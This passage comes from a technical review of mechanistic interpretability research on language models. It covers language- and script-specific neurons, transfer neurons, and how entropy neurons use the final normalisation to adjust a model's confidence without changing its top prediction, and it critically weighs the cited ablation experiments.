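| Selected with and without shuffling | 1.12 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 4.35 |
| Selected without shuffling only | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Random sets of the same sizes gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06.

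The paper draws two conflicting conclusions from these results. The first, in the main text, is that the most important neurons are those that stay selected when the surface form changes. The second, in an appendix, is that neurons tied to script matter most. In these Llama models, the shuffling results for Hindi fit the first conclusion and the romanization results fit the second.

The conflict may arise because the sets of neurons differ in size. Judging by the average overlaps, about three quarters of a language's neurons stay selected after shuffling, but only 20% to 40% after romanization. In both experiments, the set with the larger effect on Hindi is probably just the larger set.

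The ratios are also doubtful. Verma and colleagues attribute the fall to 0.31 to the 1B model switching from Hindi to fluent English, which it predicts more easily. That makes sense only if they measured perplexity on text the model generated, because switching to English would raise its perplexity on a fixed Hindi text. Their figures also imply that the intact 1B model had a perplexity of about 2,350 in English, when a value in the tens would be normal. In Gemma-2-2B, changing random neurons in the shuffling experiment gave ratios from 0.15 to 3.15, so the measurements there are very unstable.

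The text the models generated is more convincing evidence. With the shuffle-stable neurons set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B mixed scripts within single words. In one Hindi continuation, it wrote "criminal" with the first letter in Devanagari and the rest in Latin letters. Gemma-2-2B wrote the first part of "Stanford" in Chinese characters and the rest as "ford". Zeroing random neurons did not cause this. The shuffle-stable neurons seem to help keep a word in one script, which fits Tang and colleagues' example of the switch to Traditional Chinese characters.

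### Why the middle layers have so few

If language-specific neurons process written form, they should be most useful near the input and output, where tokens enter and leave the model. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving Llama-2-70B the same questions in several languages and measuring how similar the resulting vectors were at each layer. The similarity rose quickly in the early layers, peaked where language-specific neurons were few, and fell towards the end. Tang and colleagues suggest that early neurons convert each language into a shared representation and late ones convert it back into a particular language's vocabulary.

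This correlation between two curves can't show that the neurons cause the change in similarity. The explanation also fits Llama 2 better than newer models. Llama-3.1-8B has very few language-specific neurons in its early layers, so if it also converts its input into a shared representation, it must do so mostly by other means.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to examine what the middle layers of Llama 2 represent. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern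 was similar for translation into German, French and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model thinks in English and translates at the end. The logit lens can express a vector only as a distribution over tokens, so a representation of the idea of a flower may show up as "flower" simply because the English token is the nearest match. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar intermediate step when models converted Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic or Greek script. Romanized pieces of the words often appeared in the upper layers first.

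### Neurons that move text between languages

The Type-1 and Type-2 neurons of *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* are meant to do this converting, into a shared region of the residual stream and back out to a language's own region. To find them, the method estimates the centre C of each region by averaging the vectors of 1,000 sentences. For the shared region, it averages English sentences together with their translations, which assumes that this region is centred on English. It then scores each neuron by how much closer its output brings the vector to the target centre:

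score_i = average over sentences of [cos(h + n_i w_i, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output, n_i w_i is what neuron i adds, and cos is cosine similarity. Type-1 neurons are the highest-scoring neurons in layers 1 to 20 when C is the shared centre. Type-2 neurons are the highest-scoring neurons in layers 21 to 32 when C is the centre for one language.

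In Llama-3-8B, an English sentence and its translation normally have more similar vectors in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences do. Switching off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The reduction is not just a result of how the neurons were chosen, because a neuron could move every sentence towards the same centre without bringing translations closer together. But neurons that add large vectors tend to get high scores, so a better control would switch off other neurons with equally large outputs.

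The study also measured how closely each neuron's activation depended on whether a sentence was in the target language, using a correlation ratio that runs from 0 to 1. It then tested how well the model answered factual questions without its Type-1 neurons, counting only questions that it had originally answered fairly well:

| Measure | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
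| Correlation ratio, top 1,000 Type-1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Correlation ratio, top 1,000 Type-2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Correlation ratio, top 100 Type-2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Change in answer score, Type-1 off | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change in answer score, random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Type-2 neurons are more language-specific than Type-1 neurons in every language. This makes sense if all languages enter the same shared region but leave it for different regions. Type-1 neurons also overlap more between languages. For Dutch and Italian, their Jaccard similarity is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for Type-2 neurons. According to the study, many of the language-specific neurons found earlier may be Type-2.

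Among the top 100 Type-2 neurons, the ratios are highest for Japanese and Korean. The study attributes this to their linguistic distance from English, but they are also the only two of the four languages not written in the Latin alphabet, so the effect of linguistic distance can't be distinguished from that of script using these languages alone.

The drops in answer scores are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Dutch and Italian start close to English in the residual stream, and the study reports that they stay fairly close even without Type-1 neurons. Under the hypothesis, they should depend least on those neurons, yet their scores fell by far the most. Type-1 neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but perhaps for reasons other than moving text into a shared region.

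### Programming languages

Programming languages are a useful comparison because they share most of their characters. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama 7B, which is Llama 2 trained further on code. They selected the same number of neurons for each language, about 400 in the main test, and switched them off.

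When Kargaran and colleagues switched off the neurons selected for one programming language in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose mainly for that language. Programming languages share a script, so a model can have language-specific neurons without any difference in script. The neurons may still be responding to keywords, punctuation and layout, which differ between programming languages. Selecting more neurons made the effect more specific for most languages, but not clearly for C# and Java. Code in these two languages also had the vectors most similar to those of equivalent code in other languages. In CodeLlama, the effects were small and only English had clearly specific neurons, perhaps because training on so much code made the programming languages share more neurons.

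Most of the selected neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller group around layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in the last three layers. Single-language neurons for human languages are also concentrated in the late layers of this model, unlike the large early group.

### Training languages to match

Training can also change how many neurons languages share. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model based on Mistral to make its answers in other languages match its answers in English, which they call multilingual alignment. A translation model scored how well each non-English answer matched the English one, and training made the better-matching answers more likely.

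One study used a variant of LAPE that also favours neurons with a high activation probability in at least one language. The variant labels neurons "language-specific" if they are often active in only one of ten languages, "language-related" if in two to nine, and "general" if in all ten.

Training on Chinese and German alone raised average accuracy on mathematical word problems from 57.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy also rose in languages not used in the training, from 56.8% to 69.2% in French and from 50.4% to 59.2% in Swahili. An answer counted as correct only if it was in the right language, so some of the gain could come from fewer answers in the wrong language.

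The trained languages lost an average of 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 language-related ones. The other languages changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205. These changes are modest, since the average non-English language had 613 language-specific and 2,006 language-related neurons before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the newly shared neurons help the improvement spread to other languages, but they did not test this by switching those neurons off.

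The neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified as language-specific changed more with a different set of mathematical problems than with alignment training. About 96% were the same before and after alignment, but only 81% were the same across the two sets of problems.

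## How does an entropy neuron change confidence without changing the prediction?

An entropy neuron changes the length of the residual stream vector by writing in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by its new length, so all the logits shrink or grow by about the same factor. The tokens keep their ranking, but the probability distribution over them becomes flatter or sharper.

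### Large weights with little effect on the logits

GPT-2 has a few neurons in its last MLP layer that have very large output weights but barely change any logit relative to the others. This is surprising because a neuron in that layer can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding, so large output weights should raise or lower some logits a lot. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, so these weights should stay large only if they reduce the model's loss.

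In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed neurons of this kind while building a tool that displays a model's computation as a graph. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but converting those weights into a distribution over the vocabulary gave a result closer to uniform than for other neurons. Katz and Belinkov called them regularisation neurons and suggested that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by intervening on the neurons.

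In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that neurons with large weights were probably important, because weight decay penalises large weights during training. They examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium and found that most respond to the marker at the start of a text. But the 15th largest, in the last layer, had a direct effect on the logits that varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron in the model. They suspected that it acts through the final normalisation, much like a change in temperature, the number that divides all the logits before the softmax.

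To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the large neuron's activation greatly increased the number that the normalisation divides by. It also raised the output entropy, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called this neuron an entropy neuron. In the previous layer, they found another large neuron whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron.

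The random sample in this experiment excluded neurons with very large weights as well as those with very little effect on the logits, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the size of a neuron's weights from that of their direction. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that fixing an activation at a large value shows what a neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues later addressed both problems by working out which directions the neurons write to and by ablating them on ordinary text.

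### From a longer vector to smaller logits

The mechanism is easiest to follow without LayerNorm's centring step and its learned scale and offset. The normalisation then divides the residual stream vector x by a number s that is proportional to the vector's length. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes this step geometrically, as moving every vector onto the surface of a sphere while keeping its direction. With W_U for the unembedding, the logits are:

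z = W_U x / s

Suppose a neuron adds its activation n times its output weights w, and w lies in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero. The numerator stays nearly the same:

W_U (x + n w) = W_U x + n W_U w ≈ W_U x

But the vector now has a different length, so the normalisation divides by a new number, s′. The new logits are therefore:

z′ ≈ (s / s′) z

If the vector has become longer, s / s′ is less than 1 and all the logits shrink by the same factor. This is equivalent to using a temperature of s′ / s. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that such a change does not affect a model's accuracy.

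How much the logits shrink depends on how long the added vector is. If it is at right angles to x and k times as long, Pythagoras' theorem gives:

s′ / s = √(1 + k²)

Doubling the length therefore takes an added vector √3, or about 1.73, times as long as the existing one. The table shows the effect for a vocabulary of three tokens whose logits start at 4, 2 and 0:

| k | Length multiplied by | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
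|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 3.98, 1.99, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 1.73 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the probability of the top token falls from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy almost doubles, but the ranking stays the same. A program that always picks the top token would therefore produce the same text, while one that samples tokens according to their probabilities would pick the second or third token more often.

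The effect on the loss depends on which token actually comes next. The negative log-likelihood rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if it is the first token, and falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if it is the third. When Gurnee and colleagues raised the activation of entropy neurons, average loss went up if the model had been underconfident and down if it had been overconfident.

The second row suggests why such a neuron might need large weights. Adding a vector at right angles to the existing one, and a tenth as long, makes the total only 0.5% longer and hardly changes the entropy.

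A smaller contribution can have more effect if the residual stream already has a component in the neuron's direction. Let c be that component, r the length of everything else, and a the amount that the neuron adds in the same direction. The total length is then:

√(r² + (c + a)²)

If a and c have the same sign, the vector gets longer. If they have opposite signs, it gets shorter until they cancel, then longer. In the example, a neuron that cancelled the component added in the last row would halve the length, restore the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and make the model more confident again. That would explain the anti-entropy neuron. It may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised the activation of the entropy neuron itself.

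In a real model, the ranking stays only approximately the same. The unembedding does not map the neuron's direction to exactly zero. LayerNorm also adds a learned offset after dividing, so the part of each logit that comes from this offset does not shrink with the rest. Two tokens with nearly equal logits could therefore swap places. Llama models use a variant of normalisation without this offset.

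### The effective null space

The unembedding doesn't have to map any direction of the residual stream almost to zero. Its output has many more entries than its input, enough to preserve every direction.

To look for such directions, Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The diagonal of Σ lists their singular values from largest to smallest. Each singular value is the factor by which the unembedding stretches a vector in that direction. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to near zero around number 755 of 768. The remaining dozen or so directions form the effective null space, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

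The cutoff for the effective null space is partly a matter of choice. Stolfo and colleagues count the last 12 directions in GPT-2 Small, while Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, count the last 40 in the same model.

One possible cause of the null space is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero so that a network can't rely on any one of them. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions unused. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. The comparison was controlled, but it covered only one pair of models. It also tested only the effect on the null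 space, so it does not show that dropout produces more entropy neurons.

### Three ways to identify an entropy neuron

The first measure, logit variance, uses only the model's weights. For each token t, it takes the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights w and the token's row of the unembedding, u_t. It then computes the variance of these similarities over the whole vocabulary:

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ u_t · w / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖) ]

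A low value means the neuron shifts all the logits by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. The formula divides by the length of w, so the measure does not depend on the size of the weights. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons with both low logit variance and large weights.

The second measure, ρ, is the fraction of the length of w that lies in the effective null space. If the columns of V₀ are the directions that make up this space, then:

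ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

ρ ranges from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 Small, with 12 null directions out of 768, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. A neuron with a high ρ can still have a substantial direct effect, because the components of its output vector inside and outside the null space are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole vector. At a ρ of 0.9, the component outside the null space is 44% as long as the whole vector.

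The third measure comes from running the model. The total effect of a neuron is the average size of the change in loss after mean ablation. To find the direct effect, they repeat the ablation but freeze the normalisation, so that it still divides by the number it used before the ablation. The following score then estimates how much of the effect depends on the change in that number:

1 − direct effect / total effect

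For example, if an ablation changes the loss by 0.010 on average but by only 0.002 with the normalisation frozen, the score is 0.8. The two routes can work against each other, and the score is negative if the direct effect is larger than the total, so it is not strictly a proportion.

### Testing the mechanism in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues chose six final-layer GPT-2 Small neurons with large weights and low logit variance, and compared them with 100 random neurons by ablating each one on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the normalisation did not significantly change the effect of ablating the random neurons. For the six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases the direct effect that remained was only a small fraction of the total.

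This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the neurons were selected using only their weights and could have turned out not to behave this way. The random neurons are a weak control, though, since most of them have neither large weights nor an unusual direction. A more informative comparison, across all the neurons in the last layer, found that those with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect through the normalisation, as expected if the mechanism is correct.

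The test also counts against the idea that these neurons only add a constant bias. Mean ablation removes only variation, so it would have changed nothing if their contribution were constant. Katz and Belinkov's proposal may still be right for some of the neurons they found. They picked neurons that were active on nearly every prompt, and not all of them were in the last layer.

### Other models

Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, each of which has a small group of final-layer neurons that write mostly into the effective null space. In Llama 2 7B, they also ablated the final-layer neurons one at a time on 4,000 tokens and recorded how often the top-ranked token changed. Some neurons that depend strongly on the normalisation clearly affected entropy but rarely changed the top token. This is the most direct evidence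 that such neurons affect confidence more than the prediction.

The normalisation accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must therefore come from direct changes to the logits. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training are responsible, but they did not investigate which ones.

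Entropy neurons don't have large output weights in every model. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons with low logit variance and high ρ in five models, taking at most 0.2% of the last layer in each. These neurons had large output weights in GPT-2, as expected, but in Llama-3-8B they had smaller output weights than other neurons. Tighidet and colleagues therefore dropped weight size as a criterion.

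A neuron with small output weights can still work through this mechanism, because it adds a long vector if its activation is large. Even a short vector can matter if the residual stream already has a component in the same direction. But Tighidet and colleagues studied how ablating the neurons affects copying information from the prompt, and did not repeat the test with the normalisation frozen, so it is unclear whether the neurons they selected in Llama-3-8B work in the same way as those in GPT-2.

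### Does a small change in the logits mean a small change in the prediction?

Logit variance and ρ are both based on the assumption that a direction hardly affects the prediction if the unembedding shrinks it enough. Xu (2026) challenges this assumption in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, which covers ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In each model, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the residual stream's component in those directions with its average. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

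Xu froze the normalisation in the main experiment, so any effect had to come directly through the logits. The changes in the bottom 5% of directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

This is because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any given prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", only a few tokens such as "cup" and "glass" are likely. Slightly raising the logit of "cup" and lowering that of "glass" can change which one the model predicts. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens would have almost no effect. Xu found that the bottom directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates, but the effect was uneven across documents. In total, the bottom directions changed the prediction more than random ones did in only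 47% to 68% of the documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

As Xu points out, logit variance gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a neuron could score very low and still shift the balance between the two leading candidates. This might partly explain why so much of the effect is direct in Pythia, one of the model families Xu studied. But Xu changed groups of directions instead of single neurons, and used 5% of the directions, while Stolfo and colleagues used roughly 1% for most models. The results don't show that any particular entropy neuron changes the prediction directly. They do mean that a neuron's weights alone can't establish that it leaves the prediction unchanged, so the ablation tests are essential.

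### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing the number that the normalisation divides by, they should stop working in a model that always divides by the same number. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, created such models from four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little further after each step. As a control, they trained ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of extra steps with LayerNorm left in place.

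The models performed well without LayerNorm. On web text similar to the training data, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.76 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.74 for the control. The entropy neurons also kept their distinctive weights. When Baroni and colleagues ranked final-layer neurons by weight size divided by logit variance, the same neurons ranked highest in the original, control and LayerNorm-free models. The effective null space also remained, though it was slightly smaller in both retrained versions.

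The entropy neurons' effect disappeared in GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated the top three entropy neurons on 1,000 text sequences. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the output entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed measurably.

The result fits the mechanism and also bears on Xu's objection. Without LayerNorm, a final-layer neuron can affect the output only by changing the logits directly. Ablating these neurons had no measurable effect, so their direct influence must be negligible, even on the leading candidates. At least in GPT-2, then, the part of the null space that these neurons write to seems to have almost no direct effect on the logits.

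Two features of the retraining make the result less clear-cut. The control model kept LayerNorm, but ablating its entropy neurons had a weaker effect than in the original model, so the extra training alone had reduced their influence. The training of the LayerNorm-free models also included a term that kept the length of the residual stream vector similar across tokens, which may have made the neurons' activations less variable and left mean ablation with less to remove. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

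Models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium's average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this, because ablating the top three in the original model lowered entropy by just over 3%, compared with a total fall of about 12%. Baroni and colleagues also ablated the top three neurons in the control model for GPT-2 Small. Its entropy then matched that of the LayerNorm-free version, at about 2.79, but the loss still differed by about 0.06. They suggest that attention and MLP layers throughout the network may also do less to keep confidence at a suitable level when their inputs vary more in size.

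## When do entropy neurons act, and how much do they matter?

Entropy neurons limit the loss when a model is confidently wrong, but slightly increase it when the model is right. The best-studied ones become much more active when a model is copying earlier text. Entropy neurons rarely change which token the model predicts, so "confidence regulation" is a fair description of their effect on the output distribution, though several other parts of the network also affect confidence.

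### A hedge against confident mistakes

Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in the last layer, which is layer 11 counting from zero). They clipped the neuron by setting its activation to its mean whenever it rose above the mean, and recorded how the loss on each token changed. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model had predicted well, but raised it much more on tokens where the model was confident and wrong.

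In one web text, for example, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", but the text continues differently. The neuron is highly active at that point, which lowers the model's confidence in the wrong continuation and limits the rise in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B likewise increases the loss slightly in some cases and reduces it by more in others.

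Such a hedge lowers the average loss only if the model is wrong often enough. In the earlier three-token example, halving the logits raised the loss by about 0.26 if the first token came next and lowered it by about 1.74 if the third did. If only those two tokens ever came next, the hedge would lower the average loss when the third appeared more than 13% of the time, far above the 2% probability the model gave it. In general, flattening a well-calibrated distribution can only raise the expected loss. Training has kept these neurons, so the rest of the network is probably overconfident when they are active.

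Over ordinary text, the increases and decreases in loss from entropy neurons nearly cancel, so ablating GPT-2 Medium's top entropy neurons hardly changed its loss. But an average or typical loss can hide rare, very large errors. Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, and its median loss on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.44, because it was extremely overconfident on a tiny fraction of the text. This result doesn't measure what entropy neurons contribute, because removing every LayerNorm does far more than disable them, and the problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues excluded text containing tokens that were absent from the retraining data. It does show that unchecked confidence can greatly raise a model's mean loss even when its typical predictions are fine.

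### Repeated text

Repetition makes language models very confident. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", then "Smith" will probably follow the next "Mr." Attention heads called induction heads make this kind of prediction. When a token occurs again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability that the same one comes next.

To study entropy neurons in this setting, Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text once to make a 200-token sequence. They built 100 such sequences according to the paper's main text, or 500 according to its appendix. In the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and output entropy fell sharply, and the average activation of four of its six entropy neurons changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B, the changes in entropy neurons were among the largest of any neurons in the last layer.

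Stolfo and colleagues then clipped each neuron's activation during the second copy to its mean activation during the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the output entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model much less confident about copying. Clipping two other neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, so they seem to make the model a little more confident.

The 70% figure is a share of an entropy that repetition had already made low, so the absolute change may be small. The second copy also repeats the first exactly, so copying is always right and hedging has almost no benefit. Hedging can help only in text where a repetition might break off. Stolfo and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test on 1,000 web passages in which the same six tokens occur twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%.

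In the natural passages, another neuron, 11.2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, where it raises the entropy. At that point, a model has the least evidence that the text will keep repeating.

Induction heads help activate these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues disabled a head by forcing it to attend to the first token. Disabling the strongest induction head lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the next two heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect.

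In a further test, they replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copies. This average keeps what is common to all cases of copying but not which token to copy. Neuron 11.2378's activation stayed at about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating. That signal isn't enough on its own, though, because adding the same average output during the first copy had little effect.

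The signal also takes an indirect route. For most of the entropy neurons that become more active during repetition, the induction heads' direct contribution to the activation is often negative. MLP layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in the last layer have strong direct effects, so they may convert the signal. Stolfo and colleagues did not fully trace this route.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

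If entropy neurons restrain copying, ablating them might make a model more likely to repeat false information from its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this in five models, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They sorted the answers by whether they matched the prompt ("Italy"), what the model had learned in training ("France"), or neither. They then mean-ablated the entropy neurons and, as a control, 100 random sets of neurons, each the same size and from the same layer.

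The ablated sets were tiny. The main text of the paper puts the share for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, at 1.5% of the last layer, but this is a slip. The set contains 12 of 8,192 neurons, or 0.15%, which agrees with the 1.5 per thousand in the appendix. The table shows the results, with the averages for random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Share of last layer ablated | Answers that changed category | Switched from neither source to the prompt | Switched from learned answer to the prompt |
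|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.07% | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.11% | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

In four of the models, ablating entropy neurons switched answers that had matched neither the prompt nor what the model had learned to the prompt's answer more often than ablating random neurons did. In Mistral-7B, it switched learned answers instead. In one Phi-1.5 case, the prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. The intact model answered "English", and the ablated model answered "Japanese".

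Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than 98% or 99% of the random control sets did, which supports some effect, though not necessarily on copying. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, where the entropy neurons exceeded 92.5% and 91% of the random sets.

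It is less clear that these neurons favour learned knowledge over the prompt. In three of the five models, ablating them switched fewer answers from the learned one to the one in the prompt than ablating random neurons did. In Llama-3-8B, 3.1% of the answers that had matched neither source also changed to the learned answer when these neurons were ablated, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. So at least in that model, ablation made both learned answers and answers from the prompt more common.

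The mechanism should produce only a small effect here, because Tighidet and colleagues had the models always pick the top-ranked token, and scaling the logits cannot change that choice. The answers that did switch must have switched because of the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, probably where two candidates were nearly tied. The experiment can't measure how much the neurons change a model's confidence in copying, but comparing the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" before and after ablation would show this.

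The results also depend on the replacement value. Setting the neurons in Llama-3-8B to their medians changed only 0.1% of answers, though doing the same to random sets of neurons changed even fewer in 84% of cases. Setting them to three standard deviations above their means changed 99.5% of answers, probably because such an extreme value disrupts the model's output altogether.

### Answers copied from documents

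Copying is often the right thing for a model to do, for instance when a program adds retrieved documents to the prompt for the model to answer from. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied entropy neurons in this setting in *INTRYGUE*. They selected final-layer neurons by low logit variance alone, so some of these neurons may not work mainly through the normalisation.

The first experiment used questions about a passage, limited to cases where the model had answered correctly and its five strongest induction heads were active. Ablating these heads lowered the probability of the correct answer and raised the output entropy, so their overall effect is to make the model more confident. In all three models tested, ablating the heads also tended to reduce the activation of the entropy neurons, while ablating random heads made almost no difference. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered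 the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

An induction head therefore seems to raise confidence directly and lower it by a smaller amount through entropy neurons. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this second effect makes correct, well-supported answers look uncertain, so programs that use entropy to detect errors raise false alarms. They correct for this by multiplying the entropy by a number that is low when the induction heads are active.

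They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. For long answers to web search questions, the adjustment raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 in Llama-2-13B. For short answers about a passage, AUROC was within 0.01 of that of plain average entropy in five of six models.

These gains could have occurred even if entropy neurons were not causing the false alarms. In Kuleshova and colleagues' tests, induction-head activity predicted errors by itself, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73, and combining two useful predictors often improves on one. A direct test would ablate the entropy neurons and check whether entropy alone then detects errors better.

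### Token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons are not the only neurons in the last layer that change confidence. When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M tends to do this. The higher its output entropy, the closer its output distribution p is to the overall token frequencies f in its training data. They measured the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical:

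D(f ‖ p) = Σ_i f_i log (f_i / p_i)

They then looked for neurons that control this distance. The frequency direction, v, is a list with one number per vocabulary token:

v_i = log f_i − average of log f over the vocabulary

The values in v are higher for more common tokens. Adding a·v to the logits multiplies each token's probability by f_i^a, where f_i is the token's overall frequency, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. If all the logits start out equal, adding v once makes the probabilities equal to these frequencies.

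To isolate the part of a neuron's effect that depends on this direction, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated the neuron and then restored the logits' original component along v. If l are the logits before ablation and l′ the logits after it, the corrected logits are:

l″ = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²] v

Any change in loss that remains comes from the neuron's other effects. If most of the change disappears, the neuron acted mainly by making common tokens more or less likely. Stolfo and colleagues call such neurons token frequency neurons. They found some in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B as well, where the frequency direction accounts for about 60% of the effect of the strongest ones. These neurons alter the prediction's distance from the overall token frequencies about as much as some entropy neurons do in the Pythia models, but considerably less than entropy neurons do in GPT-2 Small.

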